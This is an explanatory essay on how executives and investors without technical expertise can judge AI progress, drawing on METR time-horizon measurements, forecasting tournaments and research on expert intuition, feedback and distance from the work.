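# How well executives and investors can judge AI technical progress without specialist expertise

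## What executives and investors have to judge, and what they can see

Technical progress in artificial intelligence (AI) means that AI systems can complete more tasks, or complete them more reliably or at lower cost. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build most of the leading models, the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Executives and investors commit large sums based on their expectations about AI progress, such as when a bank hands its fraud checks to a model, a fund buys a developer's shares, or a company commits to years of computing power.

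Most people who make these decisions are non-specialists, who can neither do the research nor check it themselves. Whether they are insiders, with access to a developer's unreleased models and internal results, is a separate matter. The finance chief of an AI company is an insider but probably not a specialist, while a professor of machine learning is usually a specialist but not an insider. A technical education helps people understand difficult information about AI, but it doesn't give them access to the information that developers keep secret, and judging AI requires both.

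### Who has to decide

The leaders of AI developers are all insiders, but their training varies. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has a doctorate in neuroscience, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has one in biophysics. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has a background in start-ups and venture investing. All of them raise money by describing their companies' progress, which is a reason to treat their statements with care, whatever their background.

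Outside investors in Anthropic have little say over the company. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public, describes an entity owned by the seven co-founders that holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a separate trust that elects most of the board. A shareholder who concludes that the founders have misjudged the technology can do little except sell.

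Executives who buy AI for use in other businesses are a much larger group. They rarely see inside a developer, but unlike most investors, they can try the product on their own work. Boards of directors oversee these executives, and estimates vary on how many directors know about AI. EY, the accounting firm, found that 37% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, cited AI experience for at least one director in 2026, up from 11% in 2022. They cited it for 5% of all directors. The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*, which draws on company disclosures up to December 2025, puts that share under 3%. Yet Morgan Stanley's *How Boards and Executives Are Governing the Rise of AI* reports that a quarter of companies have three or more non-executive directors with AI skills. If that means a quarter of the S&P 500, those directors hold at least 375 of the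 roughly 5,500 board seats, or about 7%, so the report's data probably use a looser definition of skill.

Financial knowledge is much more common on boards than AI knowledge. Spencer Stuart (2026), a firm that recruits directors, reported that 55% of first-time appointees to S&P 500 boards had financial experience. Boards have evidently noticed AI faster than they have recruited people who understand it. The Conference Board found that the share of S&P 500 companies disclosing AI as a risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025.

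Investors differ mainly in their access to companies. Venture investors, who buy stakes in private companies, can question the founders. They sometimes see unreleased products, though usually the ones a founder chooses to show. Public-market investors, who buy listed shares, work from what a company must publish by law and whatever else it chooses to disclose.

### Benchmarks and time horizons

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as mathematics problems or legal questions, on which testers score AI models to compare them with each other or with last year's models. The score is often a percentage. For years these scores were the usual measure of AI progress, but they are less suited to agents, which work on their own for minutes or hours at a time. *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, says that with an agent, one wants to know how long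 it can work before it gets stuck.

METR, a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California, tries to answer something close to that question with a measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays experienced professionals to do a set of tasks and, for most tasks, averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives an AI agent six attempts at each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a human needed. The curve falls as tasks get longer, and the point where it crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

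A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The figure also doesn't represent two hours of anybody's job, because the people METR timed were new to each task, as a new hire would be. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check.

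AI has improved quickly on this measure. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and found that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Models' judgement lags behind. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

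### Four judgements that people run together

Optimists cite METR's chart as evidence that the world is close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Chief executives have changed strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments, and Wall Street investors study the chart for hints that the boom is tapering off. The Star's article describes all of these uses, but notes that the chart covers only programming and AI research and doesn't measure how many jobs AI can displace.

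| Judgement | What a non-specialist can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Does this product work for this task? | Demonstrations, published scores, a trial on one's own work | Failed runs behind a demonstration; the conditions of published tests |
| Which developer is ahead? | Scores of released models; revenue | Unreleased models and internal research results |
| How fast is capability rising? | Trend charts, successive releases, outside testers' conclusions | Much of the evidence behind those conclusions |
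| When will a distant milestone such as AGI arrive? | Experts' statements and forecasts | The outcome, and often the reasoning or definition behind a date |

Whether a product works is the question on which a buyer has most to go on, but only if the buyer gets a measure that bears on the business. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Leaders Should Know About Measuring AI Project Value* has a good illustration, from the older kind of AI that predicts outcomes rather than writing text. A bank handles 100 million card payments a year. One in a thousand is fraudulent and costs $500, so with no model the bank loses $50 million. Blocking an honest payment costs it $100. A fraud model that is right 99.8% of the time saves the bank $16 million, while a "model" that approves everything is right 99.9% of the time and saves nothing. The arithmetic implies that the useful model misses about 35,000 frauds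 and blocks about 165,000 honest payments. That is twice as many mistakes, but most of them are the cheap kind. An executive who saw only the accuracy figures would pick the wrong one. (The hard part in practice is the $100 and the $500, which the bank has to estimate for itself.)

A time horizon can't replace a trial either. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Somebody with a two-hour task can't tell from the time horizon which group the task belongs to.

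Rankings of developers cover only released models that someone has tested. METR warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable models. An evaluation takes at least a week or two, and in mid-2026 the list had no figure for several recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. METR also marked measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the tasks it then had, so its chart was least reliable for comparing the top models, which is the comparison needed to identify the leader.

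Revenue is the other visible sign of who is ahead, though an indirect one. Mowshowitz's close reading of Anthropic's filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), gives the company's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which counted as slow for Anthropic. Mowshowitz attributes this largely to a period when the company's models compared poorly with rivals' in practical use, while others blamed the season. Both could be true. Sales partly reflect how good the models are, but with a delay, and other factors affect them too. An investor can know that Anthropic has, by Mowshowitz's count, raised $141 billion, kept $131 billion of it on hand and committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, without knowing whether its next model is any better than OpenAI's.

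The speed of progress may matter more to that investor than the current ranking. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that in early November 2026 Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress. In an amended filing of November 10, the company said it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

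METR spent months assessing AI R&D acceleration at Anthropic, with deep access to the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's central estimate: capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. But Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and the opening note of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could speed up other developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations even for the people who saw it. Shareholders and other outsiders therefore have a credible tester's conclusion, which is much better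 than the company's word alone, but its range is wide and they must take most of the grounds for it on trust.

Public trend lines have problems that access would not fix. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that among tasks that take people between about two and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on a chart of doublings. Someone who reads equal steps on the chart as equal technical achievements will misjudge the pace of progress.

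*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) is more hostile, and compares the trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap is unsurprising, because METR describes its tasks as cleaner than real work, and because Naam is testing estimates that other people built on the chart using a separate index of AI capability, rather than METR's own measurements. If horizons on real work were shorter by a constant factor, the chart would still show the speed of progress correctly. But Naam argues that the factor is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. That part of the argument would matter to someone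 deciding how fast to invest, though five months of data from one company is limited evidence.

Secrecy is only a small part of what makes the arrival of AGI hard to predict, since insiders have not seen the outcome either. Definitions of AGI also vary. The Star's article describes it as machines able to do most of what a skilled human can do, which is a lower bar than the full range of human cognitive abilities. Two people who expect the same future can therefore give different dates because they define AGI differently.

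### Probability forecasts and the Brier score

Stating such expectations as probability forecasts, with a named event, a deadline and a percentage chance, makes them checkable. In April 2026, for instance, the reporter in The Star asked METR's researchers how likely it was that an "intelligence explosion", a runaway loop of AI systems building better AI systems, would start that year. Their answers ranged from less than 1% to around 10%.

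A single forecast of this kind is rarely right or wrong outright, since a 10% event does sometimes happen. The usual way to grade a set of them is the Brier score. For each forecast, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result; the score is the average over all the forecasts. Lower is better and zero is perfect. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance and it happens. The score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. A forecaster who had said 50% would get (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25, and would have got 0.25 if the event had not happened, too. That makes 0.25 a handy reference mark, because anyone can earn it on yes-or-no questions by answering 50% every time. (An older version of the score runs from 0 to 2 and doubles all these numbers, so scores from different sources are not always comparable.)

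Because the errors are squared, forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 20% chance can expect an average score of 0.16 by saying 20%. Hedging at 50% raises that to 0.25, and rounding down to zero raises it to 0.20.

The score reveals little about a forecaster's skill when it covers only one unlikely event. If no intelligence explosion starts in 2026, a METR researcher who said 1% scores 0.0001 and a colleague who said 10% scores 0.01. Both scores look excellent, although the colleague thought the event ten times as likely. Telling good forecasters from lucky ones takes many questions whose answers are already known, and people learn from their mistakes mainly when they get the answers soon. For AI, such questions are mostly about benchmark results and other near-term events.

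## Why feedback and distance from the work affect judgement

Psychologists long disagreed about how far to trust the intuition of experienced professionals. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career on experiments in which intuition failed, while Gary Klein studied people, such as fire commanders, who relied on it and decided well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) examined their differences and found that they agreed on most of the important points. They concluded that whether to trust an intuitive judgement depends on the environment in which the person learned to make it, and that how sure the person feels is a poor guide.

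### What skilled intuition needs

Kahneman and Klein treat intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back a memory that supplies the answer. The fire commanders they describe usually considered a single option, imagined carrying it out, and changed it only if they saw a problem. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. When researchers went through particular cases with them, they found that some of the signs the nurses had used were not in the medical literature.

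Recognition works only if there are valid cues, meaning observable signs that reliably go with the outcome. A burning building that is about to collapse probably gives early signs, but a share that is about to rise probably gives none that the public can see, because traders who saw them would already have pushed up the price. Cues can be valid without making the outcome certain. Poker players lose many hands they played well, but they can still learn because good play wins more over time.

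People also need a chance to learn the cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Otherwise, their confidence can grow even if their accuracy doesn't. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew how each would do. Figures from the officer school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, but he remained just as sure about each new candidate.

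Somebody with no skill can also be right several times by luck and take the results as proof of skill. Kahneman and Klein call this an illusion of skill and say that finance is full of examples. Promotion may make this illusion worse. Kahneman argued in a McKinsey Quarterly interview that companies tend to select lucky risk takers as leaders, and that hindsight then persuades both the leaders and their colleagues to trust the leaders' instincts. That is plausible, though he gave no figures.

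Skill at one task can mislead people about their skill at another. In a 1992 review of evidence on many professions, the psychologist James Shanteau found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and accountants, and poor performance among stockbrokers, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be good with hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule among professionals. A financial analyst may judge well whether a company will succeed commercially but have no skill at judging whether its shares are cheap. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, find in the wider literature that superior performance in one field transfers very little to others. This presumably applies to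 AI researchers too, since they find out quickly whether a training run worked but may wait decades to find out whether a forecast about AGI was accurate.

Klein told McKinsey Quarterly that entering a market, buying a company and investing in research don't really offer highly valid cues. Executives often believe that their experience counts most in their largest decisions, including these. Klein thought such decisions had enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions, but Kahneman was warier, especially about problems that are unique or nearly so. A company's first multi-year commitment to computing power looks closer to the kind of problem that worried Kahneman.

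### Kind and wicked environments

Misleading feedback is a worse problem than slow or missing feedback, and the psychologist Robin Hogarth introduced the term "wicked" for environments that produce it. Brooker (2019), in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, quotes a later version by Hogarth, Tomás Lejarraga and Emre Soyer, in which people learn in one setting and apply what they learned in another. The environment is kind if the two settings match closely and wicked if they don't. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) retells Hogarth's example of someone in a kind environment, a weather forecaster who knows how weather systems develop, has plenty of current data and soon finds out whether it rained.

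Hogarth's best-known example of a wicked learning environment involves an early 20th-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing hands between patients, and so gave them the disease and made every hunch seem correct.

Decisions about AI spending can produce their own apparent evidence of success. When an investor leads a company's next funding round at a higher price, the value of the investor's earlier stake rises, even though the investor's own money set the price. Similarly, an executive may order staff to use an AI tool and then count the number of users as evidence of its value. Feedback can also be missing, because a company that turns down a product rarely learns what the product would have done for it.

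AI also changes between when people learn about it and when they apply what they learned. METR estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or increase about tenfold in a year, at least on its mostly software tasks. An executive who tried a model a year ago and correctly concluded that it couldn't do a job may be badly wrong about its successor.

### Which judgements about AI people can learn to make

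Product fit comes closest to a kind environment. A bank that wants to catch card fraud can test a model on past payments whose outcomes it knows, then see within weeks how the model does on new ones. The cues are valid because they come from the work itself, and the bank has many cases to learn from. However, it is mainly the people running the trials who learn. A chief executive who approves one AI purchase a year based on a summary learns far less, particularly if nobody wrote down beforehand what they expected the tool to achieve.

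People who judge which AI developer is ahead get feedback every few months, when a new model comes out and testers score it. The scores are an imperfect guide, because different tests can rank developers differently and none of them covers unreleased models. Investors who buy shares based on their judgement get even less clear feedback from the share price, because it also moves with interest rates, lawsuits and market sentiment.

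Forecasts about the speed of progress can resolve fairly soon if they are precise, for example a benchmark score by a certain date. For these forecasts, a simple formula may do better than intuition. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared professionals' judgements with mechanical rules. The rules were better in 63 studies, about equal in 65 and worse in eight. Much of their advantage came from consistency, since a formula, unlike a person, always gives the same answer to the same case. For AI, the obvious formula is to assume that the recent rate of change will continue. But Kahneman and Klein add that a formula needs a body of similar cases and a low risk that changing conditions will make it obsolete. AI that speeds up AI research would change the conditions behind the recent trend, so extrapolating from it carries that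 risk.

People who forecast when AGI will arrive get almost no feedback. There are no past arrivals to learn from, and a forecaster who says 2035 learns little until then, unless AGI arrives first. Even then, people may disagree about whether it has arrived. Forecasts whose deadlines have passed are an exception, because they can show that someone was too optimistic. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasts among the tasks with practically no valid cues. AGI forecasts may have somewhat better cues, because measured AI capabilities have risen more steadily than political history unfolds. But even if good cues exist, neither specialists nor executives have had the chance to learn them, so the feedback theory gives no reason to expect that either group has developed reliable intuition about AGI dates.

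### How slowly skill shows

Even with clear answers, it takes a lot of them to tell skill from luck. Take an investor who makes yes-or-no bets about AI at even odds, each independent of the others. Guessing gets 50% right, and suppose that a skilled investor gets 60%. An observer wants no more than a 5% chance of mistaking a guesser for a skilled investor, and an 80% chance of recognising a skilled one. The number of bets this takes is

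n = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 153

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With about 150 bets, the investor would need to get at least 86 right. At ten bets a year, that takes 15 years.

The higher someone's hit rate, the fewer bets it takes to distinguish it from guessing. A 70% hit rate takes about 37 bets, while a 55% hit rate takes more than 600. Someone who has made ten bets a year on AI since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 has about 40 results, which is enough to detect a 70% hit rate but far too few to detect 60%.

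By the same arithmetic, it is easy to mistake luck for skill. Suppose that 1,000 investors each make ten bets in a year, and that 100 of them have the 60% hit rate while the other 900 are guessing. About 17 of the skilled investors and 49 of the guessers will get eight or more right, so roughly three quarters of the people with the year's best records will have no skill.

Real bets on AI are harder to learn from than these, because AI shares tend to rise and fall together. If the outcomes of each year's ten bets have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, they carry about as much information as 2.7 independent bets, and the 15 years become about 55. Hit rates are also a crude measure for venture investors, who can lose money on most companies and still do very well from one. Forecasters can learn more from each outcome if they state probabilities and grade them with a measure such as the Brier score,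 which takes into account how confident they were. Feedback on product fit is still much faster, since a team that tests a model on 150 invoices can have all 150 answers in a day.

### The certainty trough

People who can't wait 15 years for evidence of skill often rely on how close someone is to the research. *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) argues that it is too simple to assume that confidence rises with closeness and that people who know little about a technology are the most doubtful.

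The idea comes from MacKenzie's earlier book *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance systems. Much of US defence policy depended on how close to its target a missile would land, yet nobody could test one under the conditions of a nuclear war. The engineers who produced the accuracy figures knew what had gone into them and what could go wrong. People who were committed to the missile programmes but only used the figures were more certain than the engineers. Doubt rose again among people who opposed the missiles or favoured another weapon. *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007) recounts how Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate in 1964, made doubts about missile accuracy a campaign issue. *Reading Response* (Loukissas, 2006) quotes MacKenzie on how people used the same uncertainty to argue for manned bombers, for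 larger warheads, and for cancelling the MX missile.

MacKenzie's certainty trough is the dip in a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work. Uncertainty is high among the makers, lower among committed users and higher again among opponents. MacKenzie presents the graph as schematic. Its axes have no units and it isn't based on measurements of a sample of people, so it can't be used to calculate how much more certain users are than makers. It also shows certainty rather than error, so the committed users may turn out to be right.

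Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, give two reasons why people a short distance from the research might be more certain about it than the scientists doing it. The first is that scientists at the centre of a dispute constantly hear their rivals' objections, while everyone else hears about the dispute from colleagues, journals and the news, which condense and simplify it. The second is that people who use science have to act on it. They must decide whether to fund a project, for example, and small uncertainties don't help them choose. Once they have decided, the decision makes the remaining doubts harder to sustain. Both reasons fit executives and investors well. A board paper on AI summarises material that has already been summarised, and the board has to vote yes or no on it.

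Kahneman and Klein give a psychological reason to expect the same thing. People's confidence often depends on how consistent their information is, so weak but repetitive evidence can make them very confident. For example, someone who sees METR's chart in a consultant's slides, a newspaper and a start-up's pitch has still seen only one piece of evidence.

The trough therefore predicts that executives who have staked their strategy on AI, and investors who hold AI shares, will be surer about its progress than the researchers who produce it. Doubts should be strongest among those researchers and among people who reject the technology or prefer an alternative. The prediction is hard to apply to the head of an AI developer. Hassabis, for example, trained as a researcher, runs a laboratory and promotes its work, so he belongs in more than one place on the graph.

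Evidence from climate science suggests that this difficulty is common. Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist, says in The Christian Science Monitor's *Behind the climate hype* that "The more you know about models, the less you trust them", which is consistent with the trough. But Myanna Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists they work with, found it difficult to separate producers of knowledge from users, partly because a climate model is produced in several places. The same problem arises in AI, where developers' staff use their own models every day and many companies build products on models they didn't train.

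### Fluency and borrowed expertise

While MacKenzie's trough concerns how certain people are, the sociologist Harry Collins studied how much a person can understand without doing the research. From the mid-1990s he spent years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, and learned to discuss their work fluently without being able to do it. Collins and Evans call this interactional expertise, and contrast it with contributory expertise, which is enough skill to add to the field.

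Collins later tested this fluency. A gravitational-wave physicist put seven technical questions to Collins and to another physicist in the field, and nine more physicists read the two sets of answers without names attached. Seven couldn't tell which set came from Collins, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist. The test was small but demanding for a sociologist. This fluency fades without constant contact with the field, which matters a lot in AI because its vocabulary and facts go out of date quickly.

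According to Collins, managers and peer reviewers also rely on interactional expertise when they make decisions in areas where they have no training. "There would be no science without interactional expertise," he told Physics World. If he is right, hours of conversation with researchers should count for more than degrees. An investor who talks with AI researchers every week could learn to follow their arguments and notice a weak answer without ever training a model, but an executive who only reads a monthly briefing could not.

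Collins and Evans suggest that managers of large scientific projects use referred expertise, which comes from having done research in a related science. (The name comes from referred pain, which people feel in one part of the body because of an injury in another.) A manager who has done research knows what contributing to a field takes, even when the field is somebody else's. They describe an argument about the management of a project to detect gravitational waves. One scientist complained that after two years the project manager still didn't really know what the detection involved. A manager on the other side insisted that running the project was itself technical work, and more sophisticated than work in a single laboratory.

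For *They give you the keys and say 'drive it!'*, Collins and Sanders (2007) interviewed two directors of large scientific projects. The directors had to make technical decisions about sciences to which they had never contributed, in a way that the scientists would respect. Collins and Sanders conclude that they did this by combining interactional and referred expertise, and suggest that the analysis might apply to management in general. The interviews can show how these two directors worked, which isn't enough to establish that managers with this background make better decisions than managers without it.

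A reviewer in Physics World argued, against Collins and Evans, that a physicist from another field would referee a paper on gravitational waves better than a sociologist who could pass for a specialist in conversation. The reviewer's reason was that experience of doing physics matters more than a qualitative grasp of the issues. By the same reasoning, leaders such as Hassabis and Amodei, who did research in other sciences, would judge AI progress better than an investor who has only learned to talk like a specialist.

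### Where the predictions conflict

Suppose a company puts a former chemical engineer in charge of its AI strategy. On the referred-expertise view, this is a good choice because the engineer knows how often promising results fail outside the laboratory and what a well-run test looks like. On Kahneman and Klein's account, the worry is that success in chemical engineering could make the engineer confident about AI without providing any feedback on AI. Both could be right about different tasks. Research experience probably helps someone question a team about a failed trial, but there is much less reason to think it helps them predict when AGI will arrive.

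The sources also conflict over fluency. Collins considers talking like a specialist a real form of understanding. Kahneman and Klein judge expertise by whether someone has had prompt and clear feedback on their judgements, and a conversation provides little of that about the future. Fluency might even do harm, because someone who knows the language can tell a more coherent story and so feel surer of it. It also passes on the specialists' shared mistakes, so if most AI researchers were wrong about how long a method would keep working, an investor who had learned to think as they do would be wrong too.

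The theories also differ on what closeness to the work is good for. The trough implies that people who want to know how uncertain a result is should ask its makers. The feedback theory implies that if the makers are more doubtful than others about AGI timelines, their doubt is a sign of honesty but doesn't make their predicted dates more accurate.

Klein also gave McKinsey Quarterly the example of Lou Gerstner, who took over IBM in the 1990s. Gerstner didn't understand the computer industry and didn't pretend to, and according to Klein he gained people's trust quickly. This is slight evidence against the idea that leaders need a technical background, but it is a single case, and it concerns winning trust, which is easier to observe than good technical judgement.

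Studies of missiles, gravitational waves and climate models suggest what to look for in AI, but they can't settle how feedback and distance affect judgement there, and they give no estimate of how large the effects would be. Nuclear missiles had very few buyers and nobody could try them out, whereas anyone can try an AI model on their own work, which might make committed users less certain than their counterparts in the missile programmes. Engineers also design a guidance system part by part, while AI developers have to test a trained model to find out what it can do, and users sometimes discover abilities and faults that the developer missed. Many AI researchers hold shares in the companies they work for, which makes them both makers and committed supporters, two groups that MacKenzie put on different parts of the curve he sketched.

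### Whether outsiders judge better

Closeness to the work may itself impair judgement. A researcher who has spent ten years on one method has reasons to believe in it that an outsider lacks and that have little to do with the evidence. Lahsen's study gives this some support, finding that climate modellers were sometimes less able than some users to identify the shortcomings of their own models. However, many of those users were atmospheric scientists rather than lay people.

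Martin Fleischmann co-founded the field of cold fusion and was one of the most qualified people in the world to judge it. Collins and Evans reported in 2002 that he still believed in it, when most people who followed the news knew that scientists had tried it and found it wanting. Ordinary newspaper readers were closer to the scientific consensus than he was, but they had taken their view from other scientists, who had run the experiments.

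Executives and investors have a stake in AI progress too. A fund manager may not care which training method wins but still care very much that AI shares don't fall, and a chief executive who has announced an AI strategy has a reputation to protect. Even if they don't share researchers' biases, they may have stronger ones of their own. Researchers also work among rivals who are happy to point out their mistakes, while people in a boardroom seldom correct the person in charge.

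The organisers of a forecasting study could settle the matter by asking AI researchers, committed executives and investors, and people with no stake the same questions at the same time. Participants would first declare which methods they had worked on and which shares they held, then give their answers as probabilities. The study would need hundreds of questions, for the same reason that one investor needs 150 bets, and the questions would need to resolve within a year or so. If researchers did worse than outsiders only on questions about their own methods, attachment would be the likely cause. If they did worse on everything, a general lack of forecasting skill would be more likely. To find out how much access matters, the organisers could show half of the outsiders a developer's confidential results and see whether their forecasts improved.

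## What scored forecasts show about experts and outsiders

The fullest comparison of this kind so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Superforecasters have a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments and are usually not AI specialists. The experts came from several fields because the questions covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument. They wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's forecasts, and whether accuracy on short-term questions was associated with particular beliefs about the long term. Of the 172 questions, 38 had answers by mid-2025.

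### What specialist knowledge added

Experts and outsiders both underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
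| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters in every row, but the olympiad question shows that a less wrong forecast can still score badly. The experts' forecast for gold was 8.6%, nearly four times the superforecasters' 2.3%. Under Brier scoring, where lower is better, a forecast of 8.6% scores 0.84 on that question and a forecast of 2.3% scores 0.95, while a guess of 50% scores 0.25.

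The four outcomes are also weaker evidence for expertise than four unrelated outcomes would be, because they all depended mainly on how fast language models would improve. A group that expected fast improvement would score well on all four.

The experts' optimism made them less accurate on other questions. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, but this made them more accurate only on AI. They may have known more about AI, but the pattern fits equally well with specialists tending to be too optimistic about their own technology, and AI happening to be the field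 where optimism was more accurate.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups practically tied. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the third percentile.

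Lack of technical training can't fully explain the public's poor result, since most superforecasters presumably lacked it too. But superforecasters have long practice at turning evidence into probabilities and finding out whether they were right. Kahneman and Klein consider this kind of feedback necessary for skill, and it seems to have made up for a lot of missing subject knowledge, at least when AI was only one of several subjects.

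### An earlier contest over benchmarks

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, used the forecasting platform Hypermind to commission forecasts of the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. The forecasters predicted 12.7% on the MATH benchmark for 2022, but the actual figure was 50.3%. A single language model, Minerva, had raised the record to that level from about 7%. Steinhardt had the impression from talking to other specialists that they would have been even further off.

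He then published his own forecasts for June 2023, which gave probabilities for ranges of scores. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he had been slightly too optimistic about MATH and slightly too cautious about MMLU. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave similar answers and did perhaps a little better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result fell far outside their range.

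Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself roughly tied for first, followed by the AI experts from the 2022 tournament, then its superforecasters, then Hypermind. This ranking deserves some caution because he was grading himself, and on two questions. The tournament's participants had also forecast 2024 rather than 2023, so he could only judge how plausible their forecasts looked compared with Metaculus's newer ones.

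His explanation for the experts' improvement is more useful than the ranking. The poor forecasts he remembered were hallway remarks, while the good ones were probabilities that experts had considered carefully, with a small reward for accuracy. An executive who asks a researcher at a conference dinner when AI will be able to do something is probably getting a casual remark rather than a considered forecast.

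Some of the experts' advantage may also have come from being up to date. In the first stage of the tournament, superforecasters put only a 5% chance on the MATH score exceeding 55% in 2024, when Minerva had just reached 50%. They raised their forecasts later. Steinhardt suggested that the superforecasters might have run out of time, and that the experts might have heard about Minerva sooner. Non-specialists can learn about recent results by reading, which is much easier than learning to train a model.

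Access to unpublished results is a separate advantage. One participant in both contests skipped the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

### Benchmarks were easier to forecast than revenue

By the end of 2024, forecasters had several years of surprises to learn from. The website AI Digest asked its readers to predict AI progress in 2025, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about the future of AI.

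Almost three quarters of this group reported professional or academic experience with AI, though most of those had five years of it or less. Half of the group expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. They therefore seemed more likely than the general public to overestimate a year of AI progress.

| Measure | When asked | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
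|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = strong human solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
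| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

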